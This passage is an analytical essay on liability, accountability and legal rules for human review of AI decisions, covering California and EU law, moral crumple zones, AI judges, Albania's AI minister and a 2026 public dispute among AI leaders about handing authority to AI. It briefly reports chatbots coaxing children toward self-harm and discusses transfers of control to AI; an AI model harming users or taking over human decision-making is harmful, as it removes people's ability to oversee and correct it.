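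Replacing employees with AI may make some victims worse off, because vicarious liability normally requires an employee who did wrong, and an AI agent isn't an employee. Suppose a delivery company's AI sends a driver down a closed road and he is hurt. He may have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing or running the system. If the company supervised the system well, it may not have to pay him at all, contrary to what the accountability argument implies.

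Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq describes an earlier case in which Air Canada tried a similar defence, arguing unsuccessfully that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) connects the California law to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

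The law doesn't create strict liability. The injured person must still show that the system caused the harm, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shares the fault. Mondaq advises companies to keep evidence that they took care, including records of human oversight in high-stakes decisions. This gives companies a reason to employ some reviewers, but a company that employs them to have evidence in court may not care whether they catch problems.

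The federal government has no such rules yet, though it faces pressure to adopt them. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse.

The European Union goes further for defective products. Its new rules cover products, including AI and other software, that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person must prove a defect and that it caused the damage, but need not prove that anyone was at fault. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise later through an update or the system's own learning, as long as the system remains under the manufacturer's control. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or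 the causal link.

The manufacturer would therefore usually be liable for harm caused by Matthias's learning machine, however unpredictable the machine was. The main exception is a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may abolish that defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German bill also exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's summary of the bill at its first reading, *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

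The product liability rules in the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) wouldn't help a customer whose insurer wrongly refused her claim, because they don't cover purely financial losses. She would rely on her contract instead, since the directive leaves national rules on contract and fault in place. None of these routes requires her to find a person who watched the decision.

Many countries will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished changing their law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and five with no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order defendants to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if a defendant refuses.

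The German parliament also asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for the representatives whom foreign manufacturers appoint in the EU. These representatives are themselves liable under the new act, for products they may never have seen. Parliament wants them to be reachable, reliable, expert and able to pay.

### Whether insurance can replace supervision

Insurance separates payment from supervision even more, since the insurer that pays played no part in the harm. But this works only while insurers offer the cover. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026, and argues that losing this cover also makes human oversight harder to sell.

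His reasoning starts from the fact that customers can't see whether a provider's human experts could really step in. They can see that it assigned someone and trained her, which proves little. A provider with real experts can instead promise to pay if the work fails, since the promise costs it less than it would cost a provider without them. For a customer to come out whole on average, the promised payment *L* must satisfy

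*L* ≥ *v*/*θ*,

where *v* is the value of the work and *θ* is the chance that the customer can prove a failure. The provider must also have enough capital to pay *L*, and a court must be willing to enforce a sum larger than the actual loss.

If a report is worth $10,000 and customers can prove 80% of failures, the provider must promise to pay at least $12,500 for a proven failure. But if the customer checks the report with the same AI model that wrote it, shared blind spots might hide a quarter of those provable failures. Customers could then prove only 60% of failures, and the promised payment would have to rise to about $16,700. A provider that loses its insurance and has only $15,000 of its own can no longer credibly promise that much, even if its experts are excellent.

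Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, calibrates the model from legal sources rather than estimating it from data. He knows of no court that has yet accepted preserving human expertise as a reason to enforce these larger sums. Still, he identifies a real weakness in relying on liability, since a promise to pay is worth only as much as the provider can afford. Insurers that do sell cover might require human reviewers as a condition, or monitoring software if it reduces claims at lower cost.

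### Answering without watching

Compensating people for harm may not require a human supervisor, but explaining a company's conduct to courts and shareholders might. That job ultimately falls to the company's directors, and American corporate law generally requires directors to be human. Fagan expects them to keep their seats while their supervisory work shrinks.

Fagan's example is a company whose tax software scans the tax code and updates itself. For now, the board might have human specialists double-check the updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, he argues, the directors could meet their legal duties by making sure it stays better, perhaps by doing little more than confirming that it is up to date. The law already lets managers rely on subordinates they have good reason to trust, and nobody expects an accountant to redo a spreadsheet's sums by hand.

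Checking AI agents' claims decisions is harder than checking a spreadsheet, which anyone can test against sums with known answers. A board can learn whether the agents handle claims better than people only if someone establishes which decisions were wrong, and a checker with the same blind spots as the agents would miss the same errors. So directors may need independent human checkers for a long time, though perhaps not many. Reviewing a random 2% of the insurer's claims, at ten minutes each, would take four or five people.

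Baum and colleagues propose that people supervise agents by setting rules in advance. They also reply to the philosophical objection that it is unfair to make a director answer for decisions nobody watched. In their example, a research leader's AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour and one day forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The leader didn't see the message and may have had no way to foresee the mistake. Baum and colleagues argue that she still owes the manuscript's author an answer, because guarding against such leaks was part of her role.

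They call this strict moral answerability, using "strict" in the legal sense that it applies even without fault. It is a duty to give reasons, not a verdict of blame. She can justify what happened by showing that her rules were right and the agent did nothing wrong, or excuse it by admitting a flaw in the rules that she couldn't reasonably have known about. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The author still has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent sent the message.

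The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people can answer only for conduct that reflects their judgement, which requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. People have no such opportunity when a leak is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues, following their co-author Maximilian Kiener, reply that the research leader had an earlier opportunity to respond to the reasons against leaks, because she could have taken precautions against leaks in general.

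This is a good reply if the precautions were real. She must have been able to write the rules, inspect what the agent did and revise the rules afterwards. Baum and colleagues hold that if a system makes this impossible, she should delay using it. If her rules were sound and the software failed to follow them, the company that supplied it must answer. For some harms both must answer in full, since one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. So whoever answers must have had some control over the system, but need not have watched it work. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who pays compensation.

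### Blame without control

In practice, blame often falls on people who lacked even that control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. Here it is the technology that is protected, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had accidentally left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed it. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish doesn't deny that the operators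 made mistakes, but she traces the accident equally to managers who had ignored a recurring fault, the control room's designers and lax regulators.

Her more recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She bore some blame, since investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. But she had to sit for hours in a car that mostly drove itself, and people's attention predictably fades in those conditions.

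Companies have little financial reason to keep people on to take the blame. An employer pays for its employees' negligence, so an insurer that blames a reviewer for wrongly refusing a claim saves nothing and may even help the customer prove that someone was careless. A scapegoat can draw away bad publicity and sometimes criminal charges, but a company needs only a few people in exposed positions for that.

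The theory of meaningful human control, which Baum and colleagues adapt from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, helps distinguish a crumple zone from a fair assignment of responsibility. One of its two conditions, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that different reasons would produce different behaviour. An AI that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails this condition, however often it is right, because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. The insurer's agents would fail in the same way if they refused honest claims from a district because earlier frauds had clustered there.

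The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or runs the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The condition fails if the insurer's engineers know the system's limits but think the claims department is responsible, while the claims manager accepts responsibility but overestimates what the system can do. It also fails if the only person the company blames is a reviewer who never understood the system. Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual decisions, and one well-placed person can satisfy the tracing condition for all 10,000 claims a day.

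### People who sign their names

Some laws and regulators already require such a person. Champagne and Tonkens offer a philosophical rationale in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, their reply to Sparrow. They suggest that someone of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for what autonomous machines do. Accepting the role voluntarily makes the blame less unfair, particularly if the person can refuse to let the system run. This rationale gives little support for blaming a reviewer who needs the job and can't stop the system.

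When an accounting firm audits a company in the United Kingdom, a senior auditor must sign the report in her own name on the firm's behalf. Under the Companies Act 2006, being named does not expose her to extra civil liability. She risks her licence and reputation, but anyone seeking damages would still mainly pursue the firm.

Engineers' seals are closer to what the accountability argument describes. American states require a licensed engineer to seal the plans for many buildings and structures, and she may generally seal only work that she prepared or directly supervised. An engineer who seals plans she had no part in can lose her licence. This ties the seal to involvement in the work, although regulators have to decide how much involvement is enough when software drafts the plans.

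The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for specific areas of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Regulators can punish an executive if something goes wrong in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer £81,620. They did not expect him to inspect the code himself, but he had failed to make sure that the bank properly managed the supplier responsible for the move.

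What counts as "reasonable steps" can change, and this affects jobs. As long as most insurers employ human reviewers, an executive who dismisses hers takes a personal risk, so she may keep them even if they cost more than they save. If software monitors come to perform better and her competitors adopt them, keeping the reviewers instead could become unreasonable.

A rule that makes named people accountable can require very few of them. In 2025, for example, the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to help people recover small debts through the courts, and made named solicitors there accountable for whatever the system produces. The system needs the client's approval before each step, and it doesn't propose case law, because language models too often invent it. The solicitors are indispensable, but the business makes sense only if a few of them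 can take responsibility for far more cases than they could handle without AI.

### How many people this protects

Suppose 12 directors and senior managers answer personally for the hypothetical insurer, and each wants three people to inspect samples, investigate complaints and keep records. That makes 48 jobs, compared with about 208 if people spent ten minutes on every claim. If the company grew to 100,000 claims a day, reviewing every claim would take about 2,080 people, but the 48 might still be enough because a sample doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of claims.

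Rules that make a specific person responsible for each piece of work protect more jobs, provided someone enforces a minimum level of real involvement. Without a minimum, one engineer could seal every project. If an engineer had to spend at least 20 hours on each project she sealed, 1,000 projects a year would need about 11 engineers working 1,800 hours each, and 10,000 projects would need about 111.

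The people whose jobs are safe under this argument are therefore mostly senior, and the law either reserves their positions for humans or ties them to a licence. They include directors, executives whom regulators hold personally responsible, audit partners, engineers and solicitors. They will probably be well paid, since few qualified people would otherwise risk their careers on a system they don't watch. But if AI agents take over the junior work, fewer people will gain the experience they need to sign off on work competently.

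Front-line reviewers get only indirect job protection. The insurer will keep them as long as employing them is the cheapest convincing way to show that its managers took reasonable care.

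## Why some decisions are thought to need a human

Holding directors to account protects few of the jobs that involve checking individual decisions, but customers may want people in those jobs for other reasons. When AI agents rightly refuse a claim, the claimant may still want a person to read her letter. She may prefer dealing with people, as some diners prefer a waiter to a screen. She may accept a refusal more readily from a person. Or she may believe that the company owes her a person's judgement.

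Any of these reasons can hold without the others. A supermarket wrongs nobody by replacing a cashier its customers liked, while a state may owe a defendant a human judge even if he would happily be tried by software. People can also prefer the method that makes worse decisions. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that community pressure led the city back to human judgement, which found bad pipes at a far lower rate. Some households presumably kept defective pipes for longer as a result.

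### Preferring a person

The economist Daniel Susskind asked in 2025 what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He answers that some work may remain because of comparative advantage, though it may pay too little to live on. Other work may remain because people care who does a task as well as how it turns out. He calls these preference limits where people want a human to do the task, and moral limits where they believe a human ought to.

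Susskind traces the preferences for humans over machines to beauty, achievement and empathy. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the fact that a man painted the ceiling. Computers have played chess better than any person for decades, yet in 2022 the game was more popular than at any time since 1972, because people like watching other people push their limits. Empathy matters when someone wants another being to feel her distress. A machine may detect the distress better than a nurse, but Susskind sees no progress towards machines that feel it.

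These arguments give little reason to keep the insurer's reviewers. Customers don't value claims handling for its own sake, and most claimants never meet a reviewer. Empathy might protect the job of the employee who phones a family after a house fire, but the agents could still have decided the claim. Susskind also warns that people mistake a familiar process for the thing they want. Accountants used to offer a personal touch, but many of their clients only wanted a completed tax return and now use software.

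Even a sincere preference for human doctors or judges can give way. Susskind doubts that many people's preference is lexicographic, the economists' term for a preference in which no amount of one good can make up for any loss of another. People might even come to prefer machines. But according to a *Financial Times* review of his book *What Should My Children Do?*, Susskind thinks people will go on trusting human judges and politicians with moral decisions.

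### Believing that a person ought to decide

Susskind finds several sources for the moral claim that humans ought to make certain decisions. One is the Kantian view that only rational beings can exercise moral judgement, and that a machine can only imitate it. Another is that only a human can bear responsibility, though a person can be responsible for a system without making each decision herself. A third comes from the philosopher John Tasioulas, quoted by Susskind, who sees a solidarity between humans when one judges another, because both have a rational nature and the chance to use it.

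Solidarity is the most interesting of these, since no improvement in software could supply it. It is also the hardest to define. A defendant may feel no solidarity with a judge who despises her. Tasioulas could reply that solidarity depends on both of them being human, not on what she feels, but then it is unclear how much it benefits her.

Some people argue instead that humans must decide because humans can explain themselves. Susskind thinks this argument will fail, because a doctor pressed about a diagnosis eventually falls back on intuition, and machines may come to give clearer reasons than that. More generally, he argues that if a moral limit on automation gives any weight to outcomes, there must be some level of technology at which the machine's results are good enough to outweigh the objection. Only a limit that depends purely on how the decision is made can hold however capable machines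 become.

The test is too strict, because outcomes can improve only so far. Let *p* be the value of having a person decide, *e* the share of cases that people get wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, and *d* the extra cost and delay of using a person. A machine that was free, instant and always right would gain *eL* + *d* per case and no more. So someone who cares about both process and outcome should keep the human decision-maker for good if

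*p* > *eL* + *d*.

Suppose people wrongly decide 5% of disputes over $100 parking fines, and a human hearing costs $20 more than a machine's decision. A machine that made no mistakes would save $25 a case, $5 from avoided errors and $20 from cheaper hearings, so a human hearing worth $30 to the people involved would still be worth keeping however good machines became. If people wrongly decide 2% of criminal cases, and each mistake does $500,000 of harm, such a machine would save at least $10,000 a case. On mixed views, which weigh the value of human judgement against its costs, human decisions are therefore least secure where the stakes are highest, unless the value of human judgement also rises with the stakes, as many people think it does.

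Someone who thinks that only the process matters, and that it requires a human judge, must accept human judges however many people they wrongly convict. Susskind suspects that even people who hold this view would start to care about the outcomes.

He also expects the main moral question to shift, as AI becomes more general, from which decisions need a human to what values the AI should act on. The philosopher Ruth Chang would connect the two questions by requiring human input at critical points in the machine's processing. But a fairly small group could set the values for millions of decisions, and OpenAI's 2022 plan already included training AI systems to do some of the research on aligning AI with human values.

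### What people say about AI judges and officials

Experiments mostly find that people trust human judges more than AI ones. In two experiments that Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported in 2023, 1,822 people considered taking a case to either a human judge or an algorithm. Participants recognised that the algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted the human more and were more willing to take a case to one. They trusted the algorithm least in emotionally complicated cases.

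In 2022, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found a similar gap in how fair Americans thought proceedings were under human and AI judges. The gap narrowed if the AI judge held a hearing and gave interpretable decisions. Participants seemed to favour human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because of concerns about dignity. If that is right, much of the preference is about outcomes, and people may drop it when outcomes change.

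Other studies found more support for using AI in decisions. In a 2020 study, Theo Araujo and colleagues gave 958 Dutch people scenarios about the media, health and justice. Participants worried about automated decisions in general, but they often rated a specific decision by AI as highly as one by a human expert, or higher. In an experiment with 572 people, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich compared ways of making European Union policy. Participants considered policymaking by AI alone the least legitimate. They rated politicians working with AI as highly as the existing system on the quality of the process and its results, but thought the existing system gave citizens more say.

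Surveys show that attitudes to using AI in decisions vary by country and by task. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries, and 51% of the Europeans favoured giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of Britons were opposed. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults. Seven in ten accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith.

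These studies are a poor guide to future attitudes. Most participants were judging a description of a machine they had never dealt with, and they had nothing to lose from its decisions. The experiments also took place before AI agents were common. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to demands for decisions by AI. A notorious mistake by an AI system could instead strengthen that preference. No survey can establish what people are owed, since a majority can be indifferent to somebody's rights.

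### The case for a right

European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to certain purely automated decisions. Huq looks for a justification for having such a right against the state but doesn't find one.

He begins with accuracy. Machines often make fewer mistakes than officials in tasks both can do. In one study he cites, replacing judges' decisions with a machine's would have cut reoffending among people released after domestic violence arraignments from 20% to 10%. He takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until a conscientious official looked into it. But he thinks the law should respond to such mistakes by encouraging better machines.

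The right might instead protect a person's interest in taking part. Huq points out that a criminal defendant usually takes part through a lawyer, so the law seems to protect her choice of representative more than her personal involvement. His reply is weaker against the argument of the legal scholar T.R.S. Allan that a state can claim citizens' allegiance only if it treats them as morally responsible equals in its procedures. Huq doesn't find this compelling but admits he may not have a complete answer to it.

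He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality. But he concedes a lot by keeping machines out of decisions that involve ethical judgement, and out of those where nothing measurable tracks what matters, as in jobs with no good indicator of performance. A machine could predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, for example, but a person would still decide what punishment a thief deserves.

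More recent critics disagree about what should replace the right. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that it has "failed on all counts", from accurate decisions to dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency without relying only on a human in the loop. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a fair warning against comparing error rates alone, but emotion can also make a decision worse, as when a judge acts out of contempt.

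Lawmakers can also recognize a right without a conclusive philosophical case for it. Shany (2023) finds that they have justified new human rights by moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision could have broad political support while people still distrust machines, and lose that support later.

### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher moves the argument from the individual to the political system. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure how people take part in decisions. He focuses on opacity, meaning that people can't understand the basis of the decisions, rather than on the more familiar worry about secret data collection. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both, which threatens legitimacy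 even when the results are good.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. Software puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit beside a toaster, and workers can't find anything without the software's directions. They know why the system exists but can't follow how it works. Danaher thinks a tax authority that worked this way would fail to treat citizens as equals. In his view, citizens must be able to examine the factors that led to a decision, and it isn't enough to tell them that the system catches more evaders.

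He doesn't think human review solves the problem. Either the reviewer can't understand the system, or only a few experts can, and citizens have to defer to them. Giving everyone a personal AI assistant wouldn't help much either, because citizens might end up deferring to their assistants, as the human partners in chess teams did to the computer.

Danaher partly accepts the best objection, which is that citizens already live under rules they don't fully understand, administered by experts they didn't choose, and that algorithms can make government fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automated profiling may protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and suspects that some people dislike it because human discretion favours them. Danaher replies that designers can build their own biases into the code, but he grants that carefully built systems could be fairer. He concludes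 that resisting algorithms altogether would ignore a real trade-off.

Danaher wrote before chatbots could discuss a tax assessment at length in plain language. This ability weakens his point about comprehension, although a fluent explanation may not describe what actually produced the decision. It weakens his point about participation less, because a citizen who fully understands a decision may still have had no say in the rule behind it.

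### A judge with a better rival

Suppose a court hears 10,000 claims for unpaid wages a year. Its human judges take 18 months to decide a claim and get 8% of them wrong. An AI judge takes a day, gets 3% wrong, treats similar workers more consistently and gives reasons that both sides find clearer. Insisting on human judges means 500 more wrong decisions a year, and thousands of people waiting for money they have already earned.

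The delays are realistic. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, gives backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. He also describes the inconsistency that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call noise. A judge may be harsher after her football team loses, some judges are harsher than others on average, and judges differ over which kinds of case deserve harshness. A worker who loses her case for any of these reasons has been wronged too, by a human judge.

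The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. It wouldn't matter to him whether the AI really followed the law, as long as its decisions conformed to it. Afrouzi replies in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a system that predicts verdicts from patterns in legal texts could be right every time and still lack the kind of rationale that makes a judgment valid. This argument is strong against such a system but weaker against one that can produce a proof for others to check line by line, although even a sound proof doesn't show that the system reached its answer that way.

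Tasioulas objects that Volokh looks only at results. He opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats slaves neither listens nor explains, and prescribes like a tyrant. The doctor who treats free citizens learns from the patient, explains the illness and prescribes nothing without consent. Plato's speakers prefer the second doctor, but partly for the better results, since that doctor learns more and has more cooperative patients. An AI judge could also listen, explain and ask for consent, but it might not offer reciprocity, one of the values that Tasioulas thinks the debate neglects. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss one another's work, similarly treats the shared humanity of judge and litigant as a reflection of democracy.

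Tasioulas concedes that these values don't rule out AI judges in every context. But in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Stern (2024), an Australian appeal judge, describes a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI cannot and should not replace judicial decision-making, at least at present.

One compromise is to have the AI draft the ruling and a person sign it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to do this for disputed unemployment benefits. Software analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends a ruling, which a human referee signs or revises. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee can hardly read the transcript in that time, so the signed ruling involves little human judgement.

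It would probably be better to let the AI judge decide and allow either side to appeal to a person. If 5% of the wage claims went to appeal and each took half a day, the court would need one or two human judges, compared with about 22 if people heard every case. The effect on accuracy would depend on who appealed. Suppose half of the AI's 300 mistakes were among the 500 appeals, and the human judges still got 8% of cases wrong. They would correct about 138 mistakes and make 28 new ones. If people appealed at random, only 15 of the 500 appealed decisions would be wrong, and the human judges would correct about 14 mistakes and make 39 new ones.

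In the second case, the right to a human decision would make the court less accurate. Someone who thinks the state owes people that right can argue that it justifies the extra mistakes, and this is easier to argue if each worker can choose whether a human decides. But the employer is also bound by the worker's choice.

### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to AI. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees thought humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical,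 safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints Amodei's reply, posted the same day. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, he wrote, and even if they were right, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". In Susskind's terms, this is a limit based purely on process. On automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing drugs, his view was mixed and depended largely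 on results, though he added that people would sometimes prefer to do things themselves.

His rivals had commented earlier that month. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all "agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. In an interview on 18 November, he said that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that only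 some of the people who expected it welcomed it. Elon Musk repeated his prediction that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors".

Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly opposed letting AI govern. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

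Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the two are becoming harder to separate. Deciding a benefit claim or setting bail is both a task and an act of government. A state could automate thousands of such tasks, each for good reasons, without anyone deciding to hand over power. Altman similarly thinks that companies developing AI must guard against accidental as well as intentional transfers of control, and take competitive pressure into account, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

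### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to giving a machine a place in government. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would handle public procurement and rid it of corruption. Diella had begun that January as an assistant on the government's website for public services. It later addressed parliament on a screen, in the form of an animated woman in traditional dress, while opposition politicians protested that the appointment was unconstitutional.

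But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella had the title and a person kept the legal authority, which is the reverse of having a nominal human overseer. Citizens who disliked its decisions could still vote against Rama. In procurement, people still had to choose the system's criteria and write the tender documents. In December 2025 the head of the agency that developed Diella went under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

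The arrangement preserved the core of democratic authority, which is citizens' ability to give power and take it back. This control can be indirect. Voters can't dismiss most judges or central bankers, but they can elect a parliament that changes the law under which those officials work. An AI system could be placed under similar control, and this would preserve elected offices but very few others.

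Taking power back also has to be practical. If a procurement office dismissed its staff and ran on software for ten years, a new government might have the legal right to switch the software off but nobody who could do the work. To keep that choice open, a country would have to keep employing and training some people who could take over, even if the software did the job better. Most countries already do this with their armed forces, paying soldiers for years in the hope of never needing them.

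## What the laws on human review require

Several legislatures have required that a person take part in a decision without settling why one should. How much work such a law protects depends on what the person has to do. The law may require only that she be present, or that she be able to override the machine, or that she form her own judgement without the machine's influence. It may also require the company to prove that she exercised that judgement. The cheapest way to comply is different in each case.

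### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects their legal rights or has a similarly significant effect on them. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

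Refusing an insurance claim affects the customer's legal rights, so Article 22 probably applies to the hypothetical insurer. If the insurer can show necessity or consent, nobody has to review a claim until the customer asks. If the agents refuse 1,000 claims a day, one customer in ten asks for a person, and each review takes half an hour, the insurer would need about six reviewers, compared with 208 if people spent ten minutes on every claim.

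It could try to avoid even that by having someone click "approve" on each refusal and then arguing that the decision wasn't *solely* automated. European data protection authorities rejected this argument in their 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a bank loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would have no way to get the score explained, because the bank can't explain it and the agency, which can, wouldn't count as having made a decision.

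The ruling doesn't settle how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. A reviewer who overturns one refusal in twenty is harder to classify. The case also involved two organisations, whereas the insurer both produces the recommendation and acts on it. But the concern about evasion in the ruling seems to apply equally within one company.

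The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, has since called for more independent review. It reported on 14 September 2026 that "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thinks reviewers need enough information and independence to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they need permission and time to act on that view. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee wants stronger safeguards in the UK's version of the GDPR. These are only recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond passed with no commitments.

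The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), sets the most demanding standard, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The clinicians in the knee study would meet this standard, but Anthropic's testers probably wouldn't, because they would have added almost nothing to its classifier. A company would have to measure its reviewers' accuracy to know whether they meet the standard, and Article 22 doesn't expressly require that.

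*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) points out that even good human review can't justify a decision that nobody should be making. If an insurer's policy is to refuse valid claims from customers who are unlikely to complain, a careful and independent reviewer who applies the policy will refuse them too.

Article 22 may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes them as still under negotiation.

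### The power to override

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the company using the system. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As Bauer summarises the article, those people must know what the system can't do, guard against automation bias, understand its output, and be able to reject that output or shut the system down. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

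Bauer reads this as requiring a person who is capable of oversight, not merely present. Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer can't actually overturn its output.

Neither article requires a person to approve each decision, so in principle one small team could watch all 10,000 claims. The Act comes closest to setting a minimum number of reviewers in its rules for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

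The Act may not apply to the insurer's claims agents. In insurance, its list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. An insurer will need overseers for agents that price life policies, but may not need them for agents that refuse storm damage claims.

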